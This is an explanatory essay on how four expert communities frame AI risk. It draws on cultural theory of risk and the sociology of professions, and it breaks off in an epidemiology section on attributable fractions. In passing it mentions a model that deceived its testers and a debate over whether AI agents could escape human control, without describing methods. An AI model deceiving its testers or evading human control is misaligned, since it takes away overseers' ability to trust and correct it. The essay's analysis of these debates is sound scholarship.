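# How Public Health, Impact Assessment, Existential Risk and AI Ethics Communities Frame AI Risk

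## The four communities and what it means for them to differ

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause harm, whether by malfunctioning, by helping people who intend harm, or by doing what their owners intended. The harms range from an unfairly rejected loan application to human extinction. Four of the specialist communities that work on them are public health, impact assessment, existential risk research and AI ethics. These communities describe the danger in different words, disagree about which harms matter most, and ask governments and companies for different things.

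Each of the four is a professional community, in that its members share training, venues, methods and a claim to expertise, whether or not the law licenses them. Their disagreements have practical effects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that tension between ethics and safety researchers increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritize and which they sideline. Anyone acting on such advice would want to know whether the experts believe different things or say different things mainly because of their jobs.

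### Four portraits

Public health is the oldest of the four. It grew out of nineteenth-century campaigns for clean water and sewers, and its characteristic science is epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed across populations and why. Practitioners usually have a degree in medicine, nursing, statistics or public health, and they publish in medical journals such as *The Lancet* and the *American Journal of Public Health*. Most work for health departments, hospitals and universities. Taxpayers fund much of this work, and large foundations add money for global health. Practitioners advise health ministers and, internationally, the World Health Organization. They came to AI late, as another factor that might improve or harm a population's health.

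Impact assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on January 1, 1970, and requires federal agencies to write down the likely environmental effects of a major project before they go ahead with it. Other countries copied the idea, and practitioners extended it from rivers and wildlife to health, human rights, privacy and, more recently, algorithms. The term now covers any documented procedure for predicting and mitigating the effects of a specific project or system, usually before it goes ahead. Ecologists, planners, engineers and lawyers do the work, many of them at consultancies that the project's developer pays. They write for the authority that will grant or refuse permission. The field has journals and an international association, but it mostly produces reports on particular dams, roads and data systems.

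Existential risk research is about two decades old. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later. AI was part of the field from the start. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to hasten the arrival of AI more capable than humans. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to countering the danger in 2005 because staff had realised that such a system might wipe people out. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, later brought in recruits and donors.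 Researchers work at non-profits, a few university centres and AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. The main funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff; it renamed itself Coefficient Giving (2025) and kept its mission. The community advises governments and AI businesses, and the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits the university's own centre with leading them to take such risks more seriously.

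AI ethics is the study of unfairness, unaccountable power and other social harms of AI systems. Campos and Schiff trace it to older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots, and say that autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms, among other worries, drove it up to 2020. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds critical theory and the social study of science and technology to these origins. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the community is distinctive for putting the experience of affected people at the centre. It has conventional academic venues, chiefly two conferences that began in 2018, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). Its members work in university departments from computer science to law, in non-profits such as the Distributed AI Research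 Institute, and on companies' "responsible AI" teams. Universities, public research councils and foundations pay for much of the research. Policymakers have listened to the community, and Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategy documents very commonly contain long sections on ethics.

The boundaries of all four communities are blurred. Health impact assessment, for example, has long belonged to both public health and impact assessment, and Bristow and colleagues regard the contest between AI ethics and AI safety as a false binary. Not all four are professions in the strict sense of controlling who may practise. Public health comes closest, since it has recognised degrees and its physicians need a licence. Some countries register or accredit the people who write impact assessments. Nobody needs a qualification to be an AI ethicist or an existential risk researcher, so anyone counting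 the members of those communities has to decide who belongs.

AI safety, the research field on preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems, overlaps with the study of existential risk, and people often treat the two as the same. Much of AI safety grew out of concern about existential risk. But existential risk scholars also study nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and an engineer can work on making image classifiers harder to fool without holding any opinion about extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the term should cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. It also documents that safety researchers often talk as though only catastrophes from future systems counted.

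The choice of definition affects any attempt to measure the communities. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the narrower meaning that dominates the safety frameworks of leading AI developers: protecting highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under that rule, a paper on racial bias in a language model is classified as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a problem of frontier safety. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that this makes its finding that research on race falls under ethics "partly true by construction".

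### Frames

A community's frame is its account of what is wrong, who or what causes it, who suffers, and what to do. The four communities would respond differently to a companion chatbot that teenagers talk to for hours a day. An epidemiologist would ask how many teenagers use it, how heavily, and whether the heavy users sleep worse or harm themselves more often. An impact assessor would look for evidence that the company examined such effects before launch and committed to addressing them. Someone from AI ethics would probably start by asking who profits from the attachment and whether the teenagers or their parents had any say in it. To an existential risk researcher, the product might seem minor, except as evidence of how well developers can control what they build. These responses are stylised. Many individuals would give more than one of them, and all four could be accurate about the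 same chatbot.

A community's frame can be split into three parts: how it defines a risk, where it ranks that risk against others, and what it proposes to do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a difference in definition, with safety researchers treating alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) as a problem of control and ethics researchers treating it as a problem of justice. Most of the public quarrels are about ranking, which determines who gets money and attention first. Proposals range from technical research to permits to bans.

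Communities can agree about some parts of an issue and disagree about others. Bristow and colleagues find that ethics and alignment researchers support many of the same policy proposals, although they define the problem and rank the dangers differently. Two people can also agree on what a risk is but disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on it.

### Substantive, institutional and scope differences

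A substantive difference is a disagreement about facts or values that would survive if the parties swapped employers, funders and venues. A good candidate is the disagreement over how likely AI agents are to escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably one of the root differences between the ethics and alignment camps. People in the alignment camp generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. People in the ethics camp think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes over urgency, resources and regulation, and to doubts about whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also see a difference in values. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, while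 ethics research gives priority to people who already carry most of the burdens.

A difference between communities is institutional if it comes from their mandate, training, tools, funding or audience, and would change if those changed. Suppose a city hires a consultant to assess an algorithm that flags welfare fraud. Her report will not mention the race between companies to build more powerful AI, even if the race worries her, because the city asked her about one system and no permit depends on the race. With a different brief, she would write a different report even though her beliefs were the same.

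Two communities have a scope difference when they seem to disagree but are answering different questions. For example, a health official might name bad medical advice as the main danger of AI, while an existential risk researcher names loss of control. If the official means this year and the researcher means this century, both could be right.

Real disputes usually have several causes. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and competition among the causes of the divide between ethics and safety, but rejects the idea that these alone explain it. That seems a sensible starting point, though it leaves open how much each cause contributes to a particular dispute.

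### Why the kinds are hard to tell apart

Asking people what they believe and where they work would not show why beliefs differ between communities, because beliefs and employers can be correlated for two reasons. One is selection, where like-minded people join the same community. Someone who already fears that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to apply to an AI safety non-profit and little reason to apply to a county health department. The other is socialisation, where members adopt the community's views after they join. A graduate student might take a fellowship for the money, spend a year among people who regularly discuss extinction, and become worried too. Both people would give the same answers in a survey.

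The AI safety community both selects people and socialises them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the community develops its ideas and passes them on through career advising, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A career adviser steers already sympathetic people into jobs (selection) and, in the same conversation, teaches them which problems matter (socialisation). *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points newcomers to two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair them with mentors for a first project. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the ethnography as describing a community with close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some danger of monoculture. The other three communities also select and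 socialise people, through public health degrees and doctoral supervisors for example, and their methods are not necessarily weaker.

Selection does not always make a difference substantive, and socialisation does not always make it institutional. Medical students learn from their teachers that smoking causes lung cancer, and they still believe it after they leave medicine. A belief that someone picked up at work and would keep after changing jobs is substantive under the definition above. Where a community is formed by selection, every member may hold her views independently of her pay, while the views of the community as a whole still depend on whom the funders chose to support. If the funders supported other people, the individuals would think as before, but there would be fewer of them in the community and policymakers would hear less from them.

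Published papers do not settle the matter, because they record what an author argued but not how the author came to think it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from ethics and safety but left the study of the divide's institutional aspects to sociologists and anthropologists.

### Observations that could separate them

Researchers cannot make a few hundred experts swap jobs at random. They can look for situations that come close.

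If people's views change soon after they move to a new institution, the institution probably influenced them; if not, the views look substantive. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic and warned about the technology in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their agreement about the danger, though one left and the other stayed, is weak evidence against the idea that a salary fixes what people believe. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), a hostile commentary, maintains that Coxon held these views before he worked at any AI company, which would make him a case of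 selection. More generally, people who move have chosen to, often because they no longer fitted in. Someone who moved between AI ethics and an existential risk institute, in either direction, would be more informative than someone who left a company and kept the same friends.

Another approach is to have opponents exchange information. Suppose two groups read each other's best evidence, argue for some weeks, and end up with similar estimates. Then much of the gap was institutional, because it came from reading different journals and talking to different colleagues. If the gap remains, missing information was not the cause. The cause might be deeper assumptions about how the world works, values, or an unwillingness to give ground in front of one's own side, but the experiment alone would not show which.

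To test whether two communities differ only in scope, a researcher can ask both to rank the same list of harms by one measure, such as expected deaths over the next ten years. If the disagreement disappears, they had been answering different questions. If their estimates still differ, they disagree about facts. If they agree on the estimates but object to the measure, perhaps because counting deaths leaves out injustice or gives no weight to people not yet born, they disagree about values.

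Institutions also change while the evidence stays the same. A new minister rewrites an agency's mandate, or a donor pulls out. If the agency's staff start to describe AI risk differently within weeks, when nobody has learned anything new about AI, the change in mandate or money explains the shift. AI safety may face a test of this kind, because its funding increasingly depends on the fortunes of the companies it watches. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the field's main donors are heavily exposed to AI valuations, and asks how likely a crash is. A crash would cut the field's income sharply,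 but it would not isolate the effect of money. As one of the commenters Chen quotes observes, it would probably also mean that rapid AI self-improvement was less imminent, which would itself be a good reason to worry less.

Finally, existential risk researchers disagree with one another even when they share training and funding, so these do not fully determine opinion. Beard and Torres describe three successive "waves" with different values and methods, and add that many scholars have passed between them without necessarily noticing a strong change of mind. Campos and Schiff report a long dispute over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the danger or increase it. Some in the community want a pause in advanced AI development, while others hope to use language models to automate safety research. Open Philanthropy's money went to both sides. It helped to sustain MIRI, whose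 founder wants the pause, and it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Sharing a funder evidently leaves room for serious disagreement about strategy. But all sides take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so their dispute cannot show where that common premise came from.

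## Two theories of why groups see different dangers

Social scientists studied where groups' fears come from long before people worried about AI, mostly in research on taboo, pollution and nuclear power. Thompson suggests in *Political Culture* that anthropology's greatest achievement may be showing that different people do different things in the same situation. Two bodies of theory try to explain why. According to the cultural theory of risk, people fear what threatens the way they live together. According to the sociology of expertise, which studies how specialists gain and keep authority, people notice the problems that their work has trained and equipped them to handle. Neither theory is about AI, although *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) draws on cultural theory to study American opinion on AI. Both have implications for the four communities, some of which conflict.

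### Grid, group and the choice of dangers

Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist, had written about ideas of pollution in tribal societies, and Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, asked her to apply the same approach to the United States. Their book, *Risk and Culture* (Douglas and Wildavsky, 1982), starts from the fact that nobody can know every danger, so people must have some way of deciding which dangers to guard against and which to ignore. A 1982 review in The New York Review of Books describes one of the book's examples, a people in Zaire who faced fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning.

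Douglas thought that people choose which dangers to worry about partly by whom they can blame. The Hima of Uganda herd cattle and compete for land with the farmers they live among. They believe that a Hima who has eaten vegetables will contaminate the cows unless he fasts for twelve hours and takes a purge before drinking milk. Farmers cannot keep cows under this rule, so the belief protects the herders' way of life whether or not vegetables harm cattle. The danger can also be real. According to *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999), bad well water was a persistent problem in fourteenth-century Europe but became a political issue only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells.

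Engineers often define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its magnitude, R = P × M, and assume that the risk with the largest product deserves the most attention. Tansey and O'Riordan explain that cultural theorists accept the technical methods for identifying hazards but object to deriving priorities from this calculation, because they regard setting priorities as a political choice about fairness, trust and liability.

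Douglas used two dimensions to describe how people live together. Group is the extent to which people belong to a bounded unit that makes choices for them. Grid is the extent to which outside rules, such as those attached to rank, sex, age or office, prescribe their behavior. Soldiers in a regiment score high on both. Combining high and low levels of each dimension gives four ways of life, each associated with a different view of how nature responds to disturbance. Adams (2016) repeats the standard examples in a handbook chapter also called *Risk and Culture*.

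| Way of life | Grid | Group | Standard example | Picture of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | High-caste Hindu villager | Robust within limits, so rules should keep people inside them |
| Egalitarian | Low | High | Member of a commune | Fragile, so a small push could bring collapse |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Self-made manufacturer | Resilient, so it will recover from most things people do |
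| Fatalist | High | Low | Non-unionised weaver | Capricious, so planning is pointless |

Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, finds two claims in the theory. One is that particular fears help particular ways of life survive. If people believe that rule-breakers endanger everybody, they have a reason to punish them, and the rules last longer. The other is that people come to hold the fears that help their own way of life. This second claim predicts that individualists will play down pollution, because taking it seriously would bring restrictions on commerce, and that hierarchists will too, because complaints about pollution reflect badly on those in authority. Egalitarians, who already see industry as a source of injustice, should find it easy to believe that industry is also poisoning people.

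Douglas and Wildavsky applied this to the American environmental groups of the 1960s and 1970s, which they called sects at the "border" of society, opposed to the government and big business at its "center". As Tansey and O'Riordan reconstruct the argument, friends and neighbours who start a voluntary group have no authority to rank one another, so they adopt equality as a principle. But nobody can order equals to stay or promote them for loyalty, so the group is always close to breaking up. The greater the danger from outside, the stronger the members' reason to stick together. Douglas and Wildavsky remark, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well" for this purpose.

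The same review describes how one organisation split into two with different structures. The Sierra Club, an old conservation society, had grown quickly under a vigorous leader. Long-standing members worried that growth would change the club's character, and they won a vote. The leader left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution, while the Sierra Club continued to organise hikes and protect wilderness. This fits the theory, but the causation could easily run the other way. The leader may have built a new kind of organisation because he already worried about different things. Overall, the review found the book's anecdotes inviting but its theory thin and barely tested.

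### Cultural cognition

Sociologists use the term functionalism for explanations such as one that accounts for a belief by the good it does for a way of life. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, notes that functionalism now has a bad reputation for treating collective entities as though they could act. He and his colleagues kept the link between values and fears but looked for its causes in individual psychology. They use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to fit their beliefs about risk to those that prevail in the groups they identify with.

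They propose several mechanisms, chiefly identity-protective cognition. A person who disagrees with her group on a matter it cares about may lose friends and standing, so she has an unconscious motive to agree. This leads her to credit studies that support her side and find fault with the rest, which is why balanced information can drive opposing groups further apart, as Kahan's team found in an experiment on nanotechnology. The motive also affects her memory. People judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, and Kahan argues that values help determine which examples they remember. An AI ethicist might readily recall a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, while a safety researcher might recall a model that deceived its testers. Each could then overestimate how often the kind of case they recall occurs.

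The theory becomes a claim about individuals through the way Kahan's team measures values. Everyone gets two scores from a questionnaire, one running from egalitarian to hierarchical (H) and the other from communitarian to individualist (I). Leaving aside controls for things like income and education, a prediction about a person's concern over some risk has the form

concern = a + bH + cI + d(H × I)

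Here b and c measure the influence of each set of values. The last term allows a combination, such as being both hierarchical and individualist, to have an effect beyond the sum of the two separate influences. Each person occupies a single point on the map, so nobody can count as both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, which earlier questionnaires allowed. The scheme no longer includes fatalists. Kahan admits that he never understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life, and he fills that corner of the map with the cowboy who resents the government and rules his own ranch.

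Treating values as a property of persons takes a side in a dispute among cultural theorists. Douglas held that people look for consistency across the settings they live in, so someone from a hierarchical family will choose a hierarchical job. The anthropologist Steve Rayner thought that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people adopt one when they arrive and drop it when they leave. Kahan, following Rayner, calls these the stability and mobility hypotheses. If Douglas is right, the AI communities differ largely because different people join them, and many of their disagreements would remain if their members swapped employers. On Rayner's view, the differences come from the institutions, so the swap would end those disagreements.

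Kahan describes an experiment that would decide between the two theories. Researchers would move people at random among nuclear plants, universities and trading floors, and see whether their opinions on climate change or guns changed. He doubts that they would, and knew of nobody who had tried it. Until someone does, cultural theory alone cannot settle whether a community's fears are substantive or institutional, because its proponents disagree on the point.

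### Jurisdiction, boundaries and networks

Sociologists of expertise begin with the work specialists do. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott studied professions in England, France and America over two centuries and treated them as a single system, in which one profession's gain is often another's loss. Professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to define and treat a kind of problem. Abbott divides their work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis means sorting a client's problem into a category the profession recognises, treatment is what the professional then prescribes, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. A profession can be vulnerable if its work needs so little inference that anyone with a manual can do it, or so much that the results look like guesswork and clients lose confidence.

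A profession also needs other people to accept its claim. It can seek acceptance from lawmakers, from the public, and in the workplace, where people often settle who does what. It may not get a monopoly. Nurses work under doctors, and some professions only have a right to advise. *The system of professions*, a later review of Abbott's book for people in information work, recommends the theory for fields that are "weakly delineated and continually evolving", a description that fits AI risk well.

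Risk analysis is itself an example. The New York Review of Books reviewed *Risk and Culture* together with *Acceptable Risk*, a report by members of the new profession of risk assessment. In Abbott's terms, the report's diagnosis was that society lacked good procedures for deciding about hazards and that delays were expensive, and its treatment was more risk analysis. It ended by recommending a profession of risk management and more money for research. These recommendations may have been sensible, but risk assessors were unlikely to conclude that society needed fewer risk assessors.

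Experts defend such claims partly by saying who is not an expert. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, calls this boundary work. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who promoted science in Victorian England and competed with the Church and engineers for public respect. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as abstract and pure when he contrasted it with engineering, because engineers had a better claim to usefulness. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science is both pure and applied, but Tyndall's interests affected which true description he gave. Gieryn expects boundary work when experts want to expand into someone else's territory, expel rivals as amateurs or frauds, or avoid blame and outside control.

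In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos finds similar contests in AI. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, helped to popularise doomsday scenarios. Researchers who built systems out of logical symbols dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics, and neural network researchers for a time avoided the label "AI". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best known of them, later embraced the label and became a prominent commentator on existential risk. Who counts as an AI expert, and so whose fears count as informed, has changed considerably within one generation.

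Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue on experts in international politics, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, but Keynesian economists could be one. Such networks gain influence when governments face uncertainty, especially after a shock, because politicians may not know which policies serve their own interests. Unlike an interest group, Haas argues, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for applying the idea only to groups of scientists, when it can apply to other professionals too.

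Karin Knorr Cetina's book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares the standards particle physicists and molecular biologists use to judge evidence. The physicists worked in huge collaborations and devoted much of their effort to understanding the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at small benches, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it and try again without finding out why. Both groups were doing good science, but someone trained in one would have had to relearn what counts as a result in the other.

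In a 2013 article on the rise of autism diagnoses, Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, treats expertise as the whole network that lets experts perform a task, including instruments, concepts, institutions and lay people. Parents of autistic children were part of that network, working as therapists alongside psychologists, and the new expertise could not have developed without them. Eyal also writes about "spaces between fields", loosely regulated zones between fields such as universities, government and journalism, where think tanks typically operate. People there can combine resources from several fields without meeting any one field's entry requirements.

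### What the theories predict about AI

Public health and impact assessment appear hierarchist. Health departments have ranks and legal powers, and an impact assessment follows prescribed steps towards a decision by an authority. Cultural theory predicts that both communities will regard AI as safe within limits that experts can identify, and will worry most about whatever escapes orderly supervision, such as medical advice that bypasses doctors or a system that goes into use without review. Adams and Thompson also classed Britain's workplace safety regulator as hierarchist. Adams recalls that they expected egalitarians to complain that it did too little and individualists to complain that it did too much, and he thinks the prediction proved correct.

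AI ethics looks egalitarian, at least in its values. The theory therefore predicts that its members will blame harm on concentrated power, distrust reassurance from large companies, and want affected people to have a say. So far the predictions fit, though anyone familiar with the field could have made them without the theory.

Existential risk research is harder to classify. Douglas and Wildavsky said a sect needs a danger that is global and irreversible, and the community's close networks and reliance on trust suggest a strong group. But a sect at the border would be expected to blame big business, and many of these researchers work for AI companies. They might instead be individualists, who like technology and dislike restrictions, but individualists would be expected to dismiss the danger. *Risk and Culture* links egalitarian organisation, hostility to commerce and fear of worldwide catastrophe,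 but in AI the three do not all occur in the same community. Hostility to commerce is more common in AI ethics, where many of the harms discussed are local and current, while the people who fear worldwide catastrophe are often on good terms with industry.

Abbott's theory predicts that each community will diagnose AI as the kind of problem it already knows how to treat, with its politics making hardly any difference. Epidemiologists, who can measure exposures and recommend prevention, would describe AI as an exposure. Impact assessors would divide it into projects, each with a developer and an approving authority. Researchers who work on technical ways to control AI would see technical control as the main problem, while those who audit systems for bias and study how institutions treat people would see bias and unaccountable institutions. A community would quickly claim a new harm that its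 existing tools can address and show less interest in one that they can't, however serious.

If Gieryn is right, the descriptions will also vary with the opponent. Existential risk researchers might stress experiments and code when academics accuse them of speculation, and foresight when engineers tell them to stick to present systems. AI ethicists might emphasize technical competence to programmers and knowledge of society to existential risk researchers. An observer who heard only one of these descriptions would misunderstand what the community believes.

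Under Haas's definition, the four groups differ in kind. Impact assessors share procedures, but they can assess a dam without agreeing on whether dams are good, so they are closer to a profession. Public health combines a profession's shared training with a strong commitment to preventing illness. Existential risk researchers share a premise about catastrophe but disagree about whether to pause AI development, so they lack a common policy project and are probably several epistemic communities with one name. AI ethicists may also be several communities, because their many disciplines have different standards of evidence.

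Those standards could keep people in disagreement even if their values and interests matched. An epidemiologist looks for cases, and there are no cases of human extinction. An impact assessor wants a baseline and a documented prediction about a named system. An AI ethicist may treat testimony from someone harmed by an algorithm as strong evidence, while the epidemiologist may treat it as an anecdote. Reasoning about systems that do not yet exist may persuade an existential risk researcher, but the other three may not count it as evidence. On Knorr Cetina's account, exchanging papers would achieve little unless the communities also explained why they trust the methods behind their own.

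### Where the predictions conflict

Both theories predict the quarrel between AI ethics and existential risk research, so it does little to help us choose between them. The two communities have different values, and they compete for the same attention and some of the same money. Relations between AI ethicists and impact assessors should be more revealing. Both groups want someone to examine an algorithm before a government uses it. Under cultural theory, they have no strong reason to disagree about the examination itself, apart from egalitarians' dislike of official procedure. Abbott's theory treats them as close competitors and predicts that they will argue about who is qualified to do the work and whose method the law should require. If such disputes are common and bitter even though the groups agree about the harms, that would favour Abbott's theory.

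The two theories also conflict over dangers that no expert group can offer to fix. Experts who cared only about jurisdiction would avoid saying that their own methods do not work. Yet some existential risk researchers, including the founder of MIRI, an institute that spent years on technical research, want governments to halt advanced AI development. Technical researchers cannot provide a halt themselves, and calling for one implies that their research will not be ready in time. Cultural theory explains this better, since a fear can hold a group together without any remedy. A defender of Abbott could correctly reply that advocacy is also a line of work, with its own jobs and donors. But if every possible recommendation counts as a bid for work, the theory no longer rules anything out.

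The theories also differ on how a community would react to being wrong. Suppose that powerful AI agents operate widely for ten years and prove easy to control. According to Haas, an epistemic community whose belief about causes had failed like this would leave the debate. Identity-protective cognition suggests that members would find fault with the evidence or conclude that the danger was only delayed. Abbott would expect them to keep their tools and apply them to another problem, perhaps ordinary software reliability. The same question applies to the other communities, for instance if careful studies found that biased algorithms treated people more fairly than the officials they replaced. Members could state now what evidence would change their minds, and colleagues could check later whether it did.

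Sociologists of expertise disagree about closure, the restriction of entry to an occupation. In Abbott's system, an occupation in a contested area has good reason to seek recognised credentials that keep competitors out. In Eyal's spaces between fields, experts have reason to avoid such restrictions, because someone who moves freely among a company, a university and a ministry would lose by submitting to the entry rules of one of them. The absence of licences in AI ethics and existential risk research fits Eyal better, but it may reflect the industry more than the two communities. *The Postindustrial Limits of Professionalization* (2023) asks why high technology has professionalised so much less than healthcare, which needs comparable expertise, and attributes much of the difference to institutions that became entrenched long ago. On that view, public health has degrees and licences because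 medicine already had them.

### Circular reasoning and the problem of cells

Cultural theory can easily lead to circular reasoning. A researcher can infer that people are egalitarians from their fear of corporate power, then use their egalitarianism to explain the fear. Questionnaires can have the same problem. Karl Dake, who ran the first surveys with Wildavsky, counted people as more egalitarian if they agreed that misuse of scientific and expert knowledge was a very serious problem. Agreeing with that is already close to reporting a fear of technology. The later scales from Kahan's team are better, but they include statements that government interferes too much, so a correlation with opposition to AI regulation would not be very informative.

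The remedy is to measure a group's way of life without mentioning danger. Tansey and O'Riordan describe a proposal by Jonathan Gross and Steve Rayner to use measures such as the proportion of time people spend in the group and how often it meets, but add that these measurements would be extremely difficult to carry out. Before asking members of the AI communities what they think of AI, a researcher could record how much time they spend together, who can overrule whom, and how easily people leave. Explanations based on jurisdiction need the same discipline, because almost any statement by an expert serves some interest, and a critic who looks for the interest afterwards will find one. A fairer test would be to list each community's treatments in advance and predict from the list which harms that community will neglect.

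The functional claim has another gap, since the benefit of a fear comes after the fear and cannot have caused it. Differences in which groups survive could fill this gap. If people start many small groups with different worries, and the groups with undramatic worries break up, most of the remaining groups will fear something enormous, even though no member adopted the fear to keep the group going. This could have happened in AI safety, but checking it would require records of the groups that failed, which are hard to find.

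Putting a whole community into one cell of the typology is also a problem. Tansey and O'Riordan insist that the typology applies to social settings, and warn against using it to classify persons or entire societies. They cite a hospital study by Rayner, who found a competitive, individualist culture among the surgeons and a rule-bound one around the radiation protection officer. The AI communities are at least as mixed. An AI ethicist may work in a company's compliance department or in a small activist non-profit. Existential risk research has large donors, who resemble the top of a hierarchy, and prize competitions, which resemble a market. If fears depend on the setting, the ethicist in the compliance department should have fears closer to those of a health official than to those of the ethicist in the non-profit. Comparing community averages would not show this.

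In Boholm and Corvellec's relational theory, something is a risk when people see it as a threat to something else they value. An observer can use this definition to record what each AI community is trying to protect without first deciding what type of people its members are. The theory doesn't explain why the communities value different things, so it complements the other theories.

### The genetic fallacy

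Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and the sociology of risk makes it easy to commit. WorldCat, a library catalogue, summarises Douglas and Wildavsky as holding that Americans' concern about nature "is not justified rationally" but results from cultural bias and political goals. Even if bias and politics caused the concern, it could still be justified. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that some pollution is real: vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows ill, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. The reviewer also pointed out that Douglas had taught for years in London, not far from a liquefied gas plant. A British government report put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year, which seemed enough to explain why the neighbours might be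 nervous, without any need for sociology.

The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, argues that learning beliefs from one's group is an integral part of human rationality and should not count as a bias. Nobody can personally check every claim about reactors, vaccines or language models, so trusting people one has reason to trust is usually the best method available.

The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight an outsider should give to the fact that someone holds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is serious, and then a community warns of it. If members would issue the warning with 90% probability when the danger was serious and 30% probability when it was not, the warning triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, and the outsider should move to 25%. If their funding or friendships would lead them to issue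 it with 90% probability in either case, the warning carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero. The outsider can still examine the arguments and experiments directly.

Reassurances should be treated the same way as warnings. Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, two prominent risk analysts of the early 1980s, described environmentalists as part of a "conflict industry" that made decisions more expensive. Electric utilities financed the institute where both men worked. If the environmentalists' interests were a reason to discount their warnings about nuclear power, the utilities' money was also a reason to discount Starr and Whipple's confidence in it. Either way, people had to study reactors to find out whether they were safe.

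## Public health texts: AI as an exposure of whole populations

Some epidemiologists now describe AI as an exposure, as Abbott's theory predicts. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as something whole populations come into contact with, much like polluted air, and proposes studying it with the methods of environmental epidemiology. A smaller group of doctors and public health researchers writes about human extinction. The two groups publish in similar journals and have similar training, so training alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

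### How epidemiologists count harm

An exposure is anything people encounter or do that might affect their health, such as asbestos, a salty diet or an hour a day with a chatbot. Incidence is the rate at which new cases of a condition appear. If 40 of every 1,000 teenagers become depressed in a year, the incidence is 40 per 1,000 per year. The relative risk (RR) is the incidence among exposed people divided by the incidence among unexposed people. An RR of 2 means exposed people develop the condition twice as often.

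To work out how much of a population's illness an exposure accounts for, epidemiologists also need p, the share of people exposed. Call the incidence among unexposed people I. Exposed people then have an incidence of RR × I, and the average over everybody is

I × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure, the average would be I. Dividing the difference by the actual average gives the population attributable fraction (PAF):

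PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

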